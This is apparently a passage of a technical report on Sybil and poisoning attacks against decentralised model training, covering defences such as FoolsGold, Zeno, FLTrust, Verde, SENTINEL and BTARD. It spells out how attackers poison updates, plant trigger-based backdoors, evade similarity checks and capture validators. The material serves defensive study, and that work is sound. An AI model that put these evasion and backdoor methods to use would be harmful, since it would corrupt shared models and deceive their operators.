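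An attacker can use reputation scores against honest workers in the same way. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, at least three evaluators test each update on public data and vote on whether it improved the model. The result raises or lowers the worker's reputation, which sets the weight of its later updates. An attacker who controls two of three evaluators can vote down good work and reduce an honest worker's influence a little every round.

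Honest workers may also lose the ability to trigger a recheck. The protocol by Gorbunov and colleagues requires a majority to trigger one, so an honest minority never can, however obvious the fault.

### Two Sybils against ten honest workers

An attacker doesn't always need half of the identities. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits with ten honest clients. Each client held all the training images of a single digit, and the server averaged their updates over 3,000 rounds. The researchers then added one or two Sybils, whose data consisted of 1s labeled as 7s.

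| | No Sybils | One Sybil | Two Sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 1s | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| 1s classified as 7s | 0.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |
| Accuracy on the other digits | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |

The two Sybils made up only 17% of the twelve clients. But just one honest client held the real 1s, so the Sybils outnumbered honest clients two to one on that digit. Accuracy on the other digits hardly changed.

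The relevant $h$ in the cost formula may therefore be much smaller than the number of honest workers. If only three of 100 workers have text in a certain language, an attacker targeting only that language has to outvote just those three. At one cent per identity, four Sybils would cost four cents. This experiment is an extreme case, though, because no two honest clients shared a digit. The more the honest workers' data overlap, the more of them the attacker has to outweigh.

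The peer-reviewed paper *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2020) tested three robust alternatives to plain averaging on the server, the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, against up to nine Sybils. All three failed as the number of Sybils grew, even though Multi-Krum was given the exact number. Multi-Krum did especially badly because each honest client had data for a different digit, so the honest updates were widely scattered while the Sybils' updates were similar, and the rule discarded the honest ones as outliers.

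In another test from the same paper, ten honest clients had similar data and five Sybils tried to keep training from finishing. Many runs stop automatically once the error or the size of the updates levels off. The Sybils disturbed the model enough to prevent this, wasting the time of the server and the honest clients. Multi-Krum blocked the attack when the operators set it to tolerate more than five Sybils, but failed when they set it to tolerate only two, even though Sybils were just a third of the clients.

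### Recognising Sybils by their similarity

If one person runs a hundred accounts for one purpose, the accounts' updates should resemble each other more than the updates of a hundred strangers do, which should make the false identities recognisable. Fung and colleagues built a defence called FoolsGold on this idea. It doesn't require knowing the number of attackers, and it assumes only that some honest clients take part and that together they hold correct data for every class. In each round it calculates a weight for every client.

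First, the server adds up all the updates that client $i$ has sent so far:

$$H_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_{i,t}$$

As with worker momentum, the total is less noisy than a single update, so it shows more clearly where the client is trying to move the model.

The server then compares every pair of clients by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between their totals:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{H_i \cdot H_j}{\lVert H_i \rVert\, \lVert H_j \rVert}$$

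The result is 1 if the two totals point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Size doesn't affect the result, so an attacker can't make two Sybils look different by making one update larger. The server can restrict the comparison to the parameters that matter most for the model's output, so that Sybils can't hide their similarity by changing irrelevant ones.

The server then corrects for honest clients that somewhat resemble a Sybil, a step the researchers call pardoning. Let $v_i$ be client $i$'s highest similarity to any other client. If client $j$ has a higher maximum than client $i$, the server multiplies $s_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$ when evaluating client $i$. Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.98 to each other, and an honest client has a similarity of 0.4 to both and less to everyone else. The server reduces the honest client's 0.4 to about 0.16 (0.4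 × 0.4/0.98) but leaves the Sybils' 0.98 unchanged.

Each client's provisional weight is one minus its highest remaining similarity:

$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j s_{ij}$$

In the example, the honest client gets a weight of 0.84 and each Sybil gets 0.02. The server divides all weights by the largest, so at least one client has full weight.

The remaining 0.02 would still be a problem, since fifty such Sybils would together outweigh the honest client. The last step therefore pushes the weights towards 0 or 1:

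$$\alpha_i' = \kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$$

The server sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. With $\kappa = 1$, the setting in the experiments, a client below about 0.38 gets no weight and a client above about 0.62 gets full weight. Both Sybils get zero weight. The server then multiplies each update by its client's weight and adds the results to the model.

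FoolsGold worked well against the attacks it was designed to stop. The researchers tested it on handwritten digits, faces, network traffic records and product reviews. In the largest attack, 990 Sybils tried to make a model trained by ten honest clients read 1s as 7s, and FoolsGold stopped them. When the researchers removed FoolsGold's last step, the same attack succeeded. In general, more Sybils made detection easier because there were more similarities to find.

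FoolsGold performed worst against a single attacker because it detects Sybils by the similarity of their updates. Fung and colleagues therefore combined it with Multi-Krum. The combination withstood a simultaneous attack by five Sybils and one independent attacker, which neither method could handle alone.

FoolsGold also has practical limits. The server must receive each client's update separately, so it cannot use encryption schemes that reveal only the sum. It must also store every client's history, which an attacker can reset by returning under new names. Werthenbach and Pouwelse point out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients. With 1,000 accounts, the server would compare about half a million pairs of vectors, each as long as the part of the model it examines.

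The FoolsGold paper expects attackers to vary their updates to avoid detection, but argues that updates that differ more from one another push less directly towards the attacker's goal. In the paper's tests, FoolsGold defeated one form of disguise when it compared only the most important parameters, but failed when it compared all of them. The paper also acknowledges that an attacker with enough Sybils could evade FoolsGold by keeping the measured similarity between their updates low.

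The argument that varying the updates weakens an attack applies when the attacker has a specific goal, such as making the model read 1s as 7s. A saboteur who only wants to ruin the model doesn't have to push it in a precise direction, so varying the updates weakens the sabotage much less.

### A test on hospital records

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* compared these defences as Sybils grew from a small minority to a majority. The task was to predict which patients would die in hospital, using records of 546,028 admissions, 2.16% of which ended in death. Ten simulated hospitals each held between about 8,700 and about 105,600 of these admissions, with death rates ranging from 0.11% to 10.5%. The hospitals trained a small neural network with 4,225 parameters.

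Two, five, ten or fifteen Sybils joined the ten hospitals in round 10 and stayed until training ended in round 50. They made up 17%, 33%, 50% or 60% of participants. Each claimed to have as much data as an average hospital. The researchers told the robust rules the true number of Sybils, as far as each rule could accept it, an advantage no real server would have.

They measured the result by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 0.874. Most results for Sybils that sent random vectors are averages over five runs with different random splits, and the other results under attack are averages over three.

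In the simplest attack, all Sybils sent the same random vector. Plain averaging's AUC fell to 0.826 with two Sybils and 0.568 with five. The robust rules worked as long as Sybils were a minority, and the median's AUC of 0.892 with five Sybils was higher than plain averaging's with no attack. At Sybil shares of 50% and 60%, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all failed. With ten Sybils, the median produced a model that gave every patient the same score, for an AUC of 0.5, while Krum and the trimmed mean did worse than chance.

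Norm clipping, which shrinks oversized updates to the median size for the round, withstood slightly more Sybils. With ten Sybils, the AUC was still 0.880 because the rule used the lower of the two middle sizes, which came from a hospital. With fifteen, the median size came from a Sybil, and the AUC fell to 0.435.

FoolsGold was the only one of these rules that nearly kept its score throughout. It gave the Sybils zero weight from their first round because their histories were identical. It scored 0.888 at every Sybil share up to 60%, compared with 0.889 without an attack.

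In a more realistic attack, each Sybil trained on 5,000 real patient records with deaths and survivals swapped. Its updates were then about the same size as honest ones. The table gives the AUC for each rule.

| Rule | 5 Sybils (33%) | 10 Sybils (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| Norm clipping | 0.737 | 0.202 |
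| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |

A score of 0.113 is much worse than a random guess. The model had learned the reversed outcomes and usually ranked survivors above patients who died. FoolsGold again detected the Sybils, since they all trained toward the same false objective from the same starting model. Their combined weight always stayed below 4%.

The result reversed when the Sybils again sent random vectors but each varied its own. Their vectors resembled each other less than the hospitals' updates did, because the hospitals were all learning from patients with similar illnesses. FoolsGold therefore shifted weight from the hospitals to the attacker. With only five Sybils, the attacker's share of the weight rose from about a third in round 10 to all of it by round 26. The AUC fell to 0.464, while the same minority did not affect the robust rules.

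The reversal can be so complete because of how the server calculates weights. Suppose the hospitals' highest similarity is 0.9 and the Sybils' is 0.5. The provisional weights are then 0.1 for a hospital and 0.5 for a Sybil. The server divides both by the largest weight, which gives 0.2 and 1. The last step, which removed the remaining influence of obvious Sybils, then turns the 0.2 into zero and so removes the honest workers.

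No single amount of variation among the Sybils' vectors defeated every robust rule, but an attacker who knew which rule the server used could choose an amount that defeated it. When ten Sybils varied their vectors widely, Krum still scored 0.897 because the vectors were too scattered to form a tight group, and the median and trimmed mean fell only to about 0.79. With less variation, Krum and FoolsGold kept working, but the median's score collapsed.

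The experiment's figures are only a limited guide to large training runs, because all ten hospitals were portions of one real hospital system's data, the model was tiny, and most of the attacks were crude. Random vectors are also much larger than honest updates, which should make them easy to spot. More carefully chosen updates could do more damage, even while Sybils are a minority. On the other hand, the test left out FoolsGold's optional focus on important parameters and didn't use the goal-directed attackers that FoolsGold was designed to stop. Its failure is therefore strong evidence against relying on similarity alone, but weaker evidence of how well the full method would do against an attacker with a precise goal.

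The robust rules, by contrast, failed only when Sybils reached half of the identities, where the rules' guarantees no longer apply. The study's remedy was to accept updates only from hospitals with a certificate from a recognised authority, which kept the AUC at about 0.87 whatever the Sybils sent.

### Honest workers who look alike

Similarity can also count against honest workers when no attacker is present. Suppose two of ten hospitals belong to the same group, serve the same city and have a similarity of 0.9, while no other pair is above 0.1. The two get provisional weights of 0.1 and the other eight get 0.9. The remaining steps reduce the two hospitals' weights to zero and raise the others to one. If only these two treat a certain rare disease, the model learns nothing from the patients who have it. Pardoning doesn't help the two hospitals, since they have the same highest similarity.

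Fung and colleagues observed this kind of error in their test on network traffic. FoolsGold treated an honest client as colluding with a lone attacker, and the model got worse at recognising the kind of traffic in that client's data. Honest clients also began to look like colluders when the researchers compared only about 1% of the parameters.

The method works better when all honest workers are equally similar. If every pair has a similarity of 0.9, every worker gets a weight of 0.1, and dividing by the largest weight raises them all to 1. This may be why FoolsGold did not harm the ten simulated hospitals when there was no attack. In the digit and face tests, the researchers also gave honest clients increasingly similar data, and five Sybils still succeeded on at most about 1% of their targets. All the Sybils in those tests pursued the same false label, so they remained more alike than the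 honest clients.

Adding up each worker's history can make honest workers look more suspicious over time. Suppose each honest update consists of a shared signal plus independent noise with nine times the signal's squared length. Two such updates have a typical similarity of only 0.1. If the signal keeps pointing the same way, the totals after $T$ rounds have a similarity of about

$$\frac{1}{1 + 9/T}$$

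which reaches 0.5 after nine rounds and 0.9 after 81. Larger batches of training data have a similar effect because they reduce the noise in each update. Workers who draw large batches from the same public text may therefore end up with nearly parallel histories. A newcomer with the same data but only a few noisy updates would look more original than they do, and so would a Sybil that sends varied nonsense.

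## Can a run be protected without counting workers?

The median, Krum and FoolsGold all judge an update by comparing it with other updates, so an attacker who supplies most of the updates also sets the standard. A server can instead use evidence that doesn't come from the workers, by testing each update on data it trusts or having someone repeat the work. Each update then has to pass its own test, and a good one isn't rejected just because bad ones outnumber it.

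### Scoring updates on trusted data

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, had the server try out every update on a few examples of its own. For an update $u$, the server computes

$$\text{score}(u) = f(x) - f(x - \gamma u) - \rho \lVert u \rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the current model, $\gamma$ the step size and $f$ the average loss on the server's examples. The first two terms measure how much the update would reduce the loss. The last is a penalty for size, since a small bad update does less harm than a large one. The server drops the $b$ updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest.

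Suppose a model has one parameter, currently 1, and its loss is $x^2/2$, so the true gradient is 1.0. With a step size of 0.1 and $\rho = 0.0005$, an honest update of 1.0 scores about 0.09. An attacker's update of −5 would raise the loss and scores about −0.64. That update gets the same score whether one account sends it or a thousand do.

The server picks its examples only after all the updates have arrived. Otherwise an attacker could send an update that lowers the loss on those examples and raises it everywhere else.

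Xie and colleagues trained an image classifier with 20 workers, 12 of them faulty, and scored the updates on four images per round. When the faulty workers all sent the same reversed gradient, training diverged with the plain mean, the median and Krum. Only Zeno prevented this, though training was slower than in a run without faults.

Although the method can work with a single honest worker, $b$ must be at least the number of faulty workers. If the operators of this run had set $b$ to 12 and a thousand Sybils had then joined, the server would have averaged 1,008 updates, of which at most eight were honest. Operators can avoid this by fixing the number of updates they keep instead of the number they drop. Gauntlet, which also uses loss scores, kept fifteen workers' updates. If the server keeps the best $k$ updates and at least $k$ workers are honest, each update it keeps scores at least as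 well as the honest update of the same rank.

The convergence theorem by Xie and colleagues limits how much the loss can be expected to rise or fall in each step. With $h$ honest workers and $k$ updates kept, the part of the limit that comes from noise in honest gradients is

$$\gamma\sigma^2\,\frac{h\,(h-k+1)}{k^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that noise. The number of Sybils has dropped out. The designers now need a lower limit on the number of honest workers, which is easier to supply because they can recruit some themselves. But caution is expensive. With ten honest workers, the fraction is 0.1 if the server keeps ten updates, 2.4 if it keeps five and 100 if it keeps one.

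This result assumes that all honest workers draw from the same data. For workers with different data, Xie and colleagues prove a weaker bound on the average squared gradient, which includes the term $4bG/n$. Here $b$ is the number of updates the server drops, $n$ is the number of workers, and $G$ is a limit on the squared size of honest gradients. Once the server drops more than a quarter of the updates, this term alone exceeds $G$, and the bound is no longer useful. In experiments with such data, Zeno made reasonable progress with 12 of 20 workers faulty.

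Sybils can also exhaust the server by submitting many updates. Scoring 20 updates on four images takes 84 loss calculations, including four for the current model. By comparison, each honest worker processes 100 images per round. With 1,000 updates, the server needs 4,004 calculations, about one for every image that 40 workers process in a round.

### Comparing updates with a trusted one

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, also gave the server clean data, but used it to compute an update of the server's own, $g_0$. Each worker's update $g_i$ receives a trust score equal to its cosine similarity with $g_0$, or zero if that similarity is negative:

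$$T_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g_i \cdot g_0}{\lVert g_i \rVert\,\lVert g_0 \rVert}\right)$$

The server then scales every update to the length of $g_0$ and takes the weighted average:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\,g_i$$

An update that points away from the server's own update has no influence, and an attacker gains nothing by making an update very large. The server doesn't need to know how many workers are malicious.

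About 100 clean examples were enough in the experiments. When 20 of 100 workers carried out an attack designed against FLTrust on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the model's error rate was 20%, compared with 18% without an attack. Under the same attack, the median's error rate was 82%. On handwritten digits, FLTrust kept the error rate at 4% even with 60% of workers malicious. In a harder version of the digit task, the workers' contributions lowered the error rate to 5%, from 21% for a model trained only on the server's 100 examples.

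The number of workers still matters in FLTrust because the server adds up trust scores across identities. Suppose ten honest workers each have a score of 0.6, for a total of 6. An attacker registers 1,000 accounts and sends updates almost at right angles to the server's, each with a score of 0.05. Together they score 50, or 89% of the total weight. The average can't point against the server's update, because every update with any weight points at least slightly in the server's direction, but the attacker now largely determines its direction.

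Cao and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained model can end up from the best one, and it holds for any number of malicious workers. The proof assumes that the loss has a simple bowl shape and that all honest data, including the server's, come from one distribution. The bound grows roughly with $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $|D_0|$ the number of clean examples. For a billion parameters and 100 examples, that factor is over 3,000, so the theorem guarantees little for large language models.

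In both methods, whoever runs the server must hold the clean data. Ergisi and colleagues note that performance-based defences typically require this. Cao and colleagues suggest hiring people to label a few digits, and mention that Google had employees type on its phone keyboard to create such a dataset. A project that hands out portions of a public text collection can use text from that collection. Hospitals that train on private records have a harder problem, because the server needs records that resemble those of all the hospitals without seeing any hospital's records.

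### Backdoors that a loss check may miss

A loss check only measures how the model behaves on the server's test examples. If an attacker's update makes the model misbehave when a rare phrase appears, and those examples don't contain the phrase, the update can still get an excellent score.

In experiments by Cao and colleagues on handwritten digits, attackers added a small pattern to some training images and labelled them all as 0. They also enlarged their updates a hundredfold so that averaging would not dilute them. Under plain averaging, the finished model classified every test image with the pattern as a 0. Its error rate on ordinary images fell from 4% to 2%, so a check of that rate alone would have suggested that the attackers were helping. The rate may have fallen because the altered images made the training data more varied.

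FLTrust, which compares the directions of updates as well as removing the enlargement, stopped this attack. When a fifth of the workers were malicious, similar backdoors succeeded on at most 3% of their targets across the six datasets tested. But an attacker with many accounts may not need to enlarge an update, since each account can submit another copy of it.

### Repeating the work

If the run prescribes exactly what each worker should compute, a checker can repeat the calculation and see whether the result matches, instead of judging whether the update looks helpful. Any added backdoor then causes a mismatch, even if it has no effect on ordinary test data. The run must also assign the training data, because a worker that chooses its own data can poison it and then compute the update correctly.

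Repeating all the work would require a checker as powerful as the worker. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check a disputed result while repeating only one operation. Most of the team work at Gensyn, which builds systems for decentralised machine learning. Their method adapts refereed delegation, which Canetti and colleagues had developed for ordinary computer programs.

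A client gives the same training job to at least two workers. Each sends a hash of its result, so it can't change the result later. If the hashes match, the client accepts the result. If two hashes differ, a referee asks those two workers for hashes of the model at several points during training. The workers started from the same model and ended with different ones, so their hashes must first differ at some point. The workers rerun only the stretch of training just before that point, recording hashes more often, and repeat the process until they find the single step where their results first differ.

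For a job of a million steps with 100 recorded points at each level, the first comparison narrows the dispute to 10,000 steps, the second to 100 and the third to one. Each worker repeats only about 1% of the training, but storing the parameters of an eight-billion-parameter model at 100 points per level takes a few terabytes. Using 20 points reduces the storage to a few hundred gigabytes, but each worker then repeats a little over 5% of the training.

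A single step still consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications, and may need more memory than the referee has. The workers therefore send a hash for every operation in the step, covering its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation where the workers' hashes differ. If the workers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee consults the client's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, the earlier hashes show who changed it. The referee carries out the operation itself only if they agree on everything but the output. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

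One honest worker is enough because the referee doesn't count votes. If a thousand Sybils submit the same wrong result, the referee treats it as one claim and rejects it at the first operation they got wrong. If they submit a thousand different wrong results, the referee has to settle a thousand disputes, though in a knockout tournament the honest worker takes part in at most ten of them. To discourage this, a project might want to penalise accounts that lose.

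### When no honest worker gets the job

Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the referee will accept a wrong result if every worker on a job is dishonest. Colluding workers can avoid a dispute by agreeing on the same wrong answer in advance. Sybils make an entirely dishonest group more likely when the client picks workers at random from an open pool. If the attacker controls a share $p$ of a large pool, the chance that all $k$ chosen workers belong to the attacker is about $p^k$.

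| Attacker's share of the pool | 2 workers | 10 workers | 50 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 81% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

Adding workers helps, but each added worker repeats the whole job. A better approach for an open run is to let anyone challenge a published result, as some blockchain systems already do for ordinary transactions. Sybils can't crowd out an honest challenger, because challengers don't have to be selected. Someone honest still has to check the result and be able to get a challenge to the referee in time. The run also has to wait for challenges before it uses an update, or be prepared to return to an earlier version of the model.

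### Why two honest computers can disagree

Refereed delegation works only if honest workers get the same result down to the last bit. Different graphics processors often don't, because they add numbers in different orders and round after each addition. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the sum rounds back to 100,000,000. Doing the subtraction first gives 1.

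Processors split long sums among thousands of small units, and each design may split them differently, which can change how the result is rounded. Two honest workers would then send different hashes, and the referee would blame one of them. Accepting results that are close enough would avoid this, but it would also let an attacker make small changes within the permitted margin.

Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that performs the additions in a fixed order on all hardware. Calculations that don't affect one another can still run at the same time, which limits the slowdown. On an A100, a data-centre processor, training a language model with about a billion parameters took 67% longer than with standard software. On the older and smaller T4, it took 374% longer.

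With two workers on A100s, the whole process takes about 3.3 times as much computation as training the model once. That is far less than a cryptographic proof of correct training, which Arun and colleagues say takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the training itself. But a volunteer project would still use more than two thirds of its computing power on verification.

RepOps, as published in 2025, covers only training on a single processor in the 32-bit number format. Large runs usually use shorter formats to save memory and time. A participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight processors, so RepOps could not have checked its work without further development.

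Checking a random sample of updates takes less compute than checking all of them. A project that repeats 5% of updates will catch a worker that cheats every round after 20 rounds on average. But 95% of bad updates get through, and a caught attacker can return under a new name. *SENTINEL* also warns that some attacks can damage a model within a few steps, before a random check is likely to find them.

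### When the updates support several answers

When honest participants are a minority and an algorithm has only the participants' data to work from, it cannot guarantee a single good answer. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) studies list-decodable learning, in which the algorithm instead returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth.

In the earlier example of ten honest workers around 1.0 and ten attackers around −5, the list would contain both values. If there are 90 attackers, they can form nine false clusters of ten, so the list may need ten entries. In general, when honest workers are a share $\alpha$ of the total, there can be about $1/\alpha$ equally convincing answers. With ten honest workers and 990 Sybils, the list may need 100 entries.

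Someone then has to choose among the candidates. *Learning from Untrusted Data* also defines semi-verified learning, which uses a small amount of trusted information to make that choice. The server might test each candidate on clean examples, much as Zeno tests updates. It would have to test 100 candidates instead of 1,000 updates, but it would still need the clean examples.

*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) explains that this approach can work with far fewer trusted examples than the data has dimensions. It notes that even the best entry on the lists produced by earlier algorithms could be far from the truth, and it studies how accurate the entries can be made. For now, list-decodable learning mainly clarifies what is possible. An honest minority can get its answer onto the list, but picking it out requires outside information.

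### Workers that hold only part of the model

Zeno and FLTrust both need complete updates, which no single worker can provide when a project splits the model into stages on different machines. Each worker then passes intermediate results, called activations, to the next stage, and gradients travel back. A bad result from an early stage can make honest workers in later stages look faulty.

*SENTINEL* places a trusted verifier between each pair of neighbouring stages. The verifier keeps a running average of what the workers at a stage normally send:

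$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar{h}_t$$

Here $\bar{h}_t$ is the average of the activations at step $t$, and $\beta$ is 0.9. The verifier measures how far each new message is from the previous average in four ways, and flags the worker if any distance is unusually large. It does the same for gradients. Five violations normally lead to a ban, although a long stretch of good behaviour cancels earlier violations. If a worker is flagged, the verifiers further along are told to ignore any odd results caused by its message.

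The main tests trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 workers, arranged as 16 stages of eight. A quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious, but only a quarter of those attacked at any one time. Without an attack, the final loss was about 3.82. When attackers sent zeros instead of activations, the final loss was 11.76 without verification and 3.81 with it. The verifiers caught none of the workers that reversed the signs of some or all of their gradients, but those attacks did less damage, with final losses between 3.89 and 3.99.

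In a test with a four-billion-parameter model and 176 workers, the verifiers found only 69% of the attackers, but the loss was just 0.05 higher than without an attack. In a more realistic setting, with 128 workers on cloud machines that the provider could withdraw at any time, the method kept training stable while an unprotected run broke down.

The method is also cheap, because verifiers don't repeat the workers' calculations. *SENTINEL* reports costs of about $0.15 an hour for a verifier and $1.21 for a worker with a graphics processor. Having a second worker duplicate every calculation would catch all the attacks considered but halve the training speed.

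These savings depend on strong assumptions. The verifiers and the workers that hold the first and last layers must be honest. Only honest workers take part in the warm-up, which lasted 1,000 steps in the main tests. After that, fewer than half of the workers at each stage can be malicious, so the method still depends on counting workers.

A theorem in *SENTINEL* shows how many malicious workers a run can tolerate if it assigns workers to stages at random. With 16 stages of 100 workers, the theorem guarantees an honest majority at every stage with 99% probability if at most about 490 of the 1,600 workers (31%) are malicious. With stages of eight workers, as in the main tests, it can't give that guarantee however few are malicious. If identities are free, nothing keeps the number of malicious workers below 490.

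Sybils are also especially easy to coordinate, because one person who controls all the malicious accounts can have them all attack at once. The verifiers worked when up to 60% of the malicious workers attacked together, but beyond that they began to flag many more honest workers. *SENTINEL* does not cover backdoors, so even a successful defence of the training process would not rule them out.

### Sybils as validators

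In Zeno and FLTrust, the project's own server checks the updates, and in *SENTINEL* the project's coordinator runs the verifiers. *SENTINEL* leaves volunteer verifiers to future work and notes that they would need proper authentication. A project that wants to be open may not want one organisation to do all the checking, but letting anyone check updates can make the project vulnerable to Sybil attacks again.

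Suppose 10 honest validators score updates on clean data, and the run uses the median of all validators' scores. An attacker registers 15 more validators, which score its own updates high and everyone else's low. The attacker now chooses the median of the 25 scores. The honest validators' clean data no longer helps, because the run treats their scores as votes. A dishonest validator can also tell its accomplices which test examples it will use, so they can prepare updates that do well on them. Weighting validators' votes by stake makes false validators costly, but then the run depends on who holds the stake.

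An honest validator is in a stronger position if others can check its scores. A run could select public test examples after the updates arrive and publish them with the scores. Anyone could then recalculate a score and take a disagreement to a referee, as in Verde. A validator that reports the correct score would win even if a thousand others report a false one. This wouldn't work with secret test data, and everyone would need software that gives the same result on all hardware.

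The client can act as referee if one organisation pays for the training and can be trusted to judge fairly. For an open project, Arun and colleagues suggest using a smart contract, a program that the participants in a blockchain run and check together. They leave this to future work, partly because Ethereum's contracts have no built-in support for the kind of arithmetic that neural networks use. The contract would be only as reliable as its blockchain, whose reliability usually depends on who holds most of the computing power or stake.

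## Does proof of compute restore the bound?

Under proof of compute, anyone can still generate keys for free, but a key has no influence until its holder has shown that it did a given amount of computation. Suppose each identity must do $u$ units of work per round. An attacker whose machines can do $C_a$ units can then keep at most $C_a/u$ identities in the run. If the honest workers turn all of their own $C_h$ units into identities in the same way, the attacker's share is

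$$\delta = \frac{C_a/u}{C_a/u + C_h/u} = \frac{C_a}{C_a + C_h}$$

The number of keys an attacker holds no longer matters. Robust rules need a limit on bad workers, and that limit now applies to the attacker's hardware. "Honest majority" now means that honest participants hold a majority of the compute.

In *Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems*, Gupta, Saia and Young (2020) call this approach resource burning, the verifiable consumption of a resource. It relies on the attacker having a limited number of machines, however many identities it creates. The formula fails if the attacker can fake the work or use one computation for several identities. Even when the formula holds, honest workers must still own more hardware than the attacker.

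### One step of BTARD

The most detailed design of this kind for AI training is Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol, BTARD (Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce). It needs no trusted server, but the training data must be public so that any worker can repeat another's calculation.

At each step, a random seed determines which examples each worker trains on. The worker computes its gradient, splits it into one slice per worker, and publishes a hash of each slice. The workers then combine the slices by All-Reduce, in which each worker merges one slice for the whole group, but they use centered clipping instead of averaging.

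The worker merging the slices could send out a false result. The others can't repeat the merge, because they would need everybody's slices, and sending those around would overload the network. They can instead check that the clipped differences between the slices and the result add up to zero, as they must once centered clipping has converged. Suppose three workers send 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 for one parameter, and no difference is large enough to be clipped. The correct result is 1.0, and the differences are −0.2, 0 and 0.2. If the merging worker announces 1.5, the differences become −0.7, −0.5 and −0.3, which add up to −1.5 instead of zero.

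Real slices are long, so each worker compresses its difference into one number. Let $g_i$ be worker $i$'s slice, $x$ the announced result and $z$ a random vector that all workers draw together. Worker $i$ publishes

$$s_i = z \cdot (g_i - x)\,\min\left\{1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert g_i - x\rVert}\right\}$$

where $\tau$ is the clipping distance, and everyone checks that the published numbers sum to zero. The merging worker must publish a hash of its result before the draw. Otherwise it could choose an error that $z$ doesn't detect. With $d$ parameters and $n$ workers, each worker transfers on the order of $d + n^2$ numbers per step. For a billion parameters and 100 workers, the $n^2$ part is only 10,000.

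An accomplice could still publish a false $s_i$ to make the sum come out right, and any worker could send a harmful gradient. Random checks deal with both. The shared lottery assigns each of $m$ validators one worker to check. Instead of computing its own next gradient, the validator recomputes that worker's gradient and published numbers. If its results differ from the worker's, it accuses that worker.

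If a share $\delta$ of the workers is malicious, the chance that an honest validator checks a particular cheater in a given step is about

$$\frac{m(1-\delta)}{n}$$

With 16 workers, seven of them malicious, and one validator, the chance of catching a given cheating worker in any one step is 3.5%, so a worker that cheats at every step lasts about 28 steps on average. Clipping limits the damage it does in each step.

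The convergence proofs combine these two limits. Because an honest validator eventually catches every persistent cheater, attackers can break the rules only a limited number of times on average. If the run continues until the model is accurate enough, it takes a number of steps of the same order as without attackers. The proofs assume a fixed list of workers that can only shrink. Comparing hashes also requires honest machines to produce results that are identical to the last bit, which RepOps was written to make possible.

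### How a newcomer earns trust

Gorbunov and colleagues add a probation period so that new workers can join midway through training. A newcomer starts with an empty public record. It computes gradients on assigned data and publishes signed hashes of them, as everyone else does, but the other workers use its gradients only to test it, not to update the model. During probation, it can't merge slices or serve as a validator. Once validators have approved $T$ of its gradients, it becomes a trusted worker with full rights.

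Suppose an attacker has one GPU, which can compute one gradient per step, and wants to get two identities through probation. In each step it computes an honest gradient for identity A with probability $p$ and for identity B with probability $1-p$. The identity left out publishes a random hash and hopes that nobody checks it. The attacker can't tell in advance which steps the validators will check, so A passes each check with probability $p$ and all $T$ of them with probability $p^T$. B passes them all with probability $(1-p)^T$. The expected number of trusted identities is

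$$p^T + (1-p)^T$$

For $T = 10$ and an even split, the expected number is about 0.002, compared with exactly one if the attacker gives the whole GPU to one identity. An uneven split with $p = 0.9$ still yields only 0.35. When $T = 1$, the sum is 1 however the GPU is split, so the rule needs at least two checks. By the same argument, the best strategy for an attacker with 50 GPUs is to run 50 identities honestly.

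An attacker might instead take its identities through probation one after another. To prevent this, a trusted worker must keep publishing correct hashes, and a single missing or false one gets it banned. Suppose 16 workers have two validators per step, so each worker is checked about once every eight steps and ten approvals take about 80 steps. If the attacker's only GPU spends those 80 steps on a second identity, the first must publish false hashes throughout, and its chance of escaping every check is about 1 in 40,000.

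Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Identity Creation* why this continuing duty matters. When a defence charges only for creating an identity, the cost per round falls the longer the identity lasts. An identity that costs $100 to create and lasts 1,000 rounds costs ten cents a round, and a patient attacker can collect as many as it likes. In BTARD, the attacker has to spend compute on every identity in every step.

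### What the entry rule leaves open

The calculation above assumes that the workers have identical computers and that the attacker controls less than half of them. It also assumes that nobody can obtain a gradient with less computation than calculating it takes, or reuse one from another worker or an earlier step. Finally, it assumes that signatures and hashes are secure and that Sybils can't stop messages from reaching honest workers.

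Attackers can also skip some work that honest workers must do. A malicious validator that approves its target without checking it can use the time saved to support another identity. With two validators among 16 workers, for example, each worker spends an eighth of its steps validating, so seven malicious GPUs could support about eight identities. Against eight honest workers, the attacker would then hold half of the identities with about 47% of the compute.

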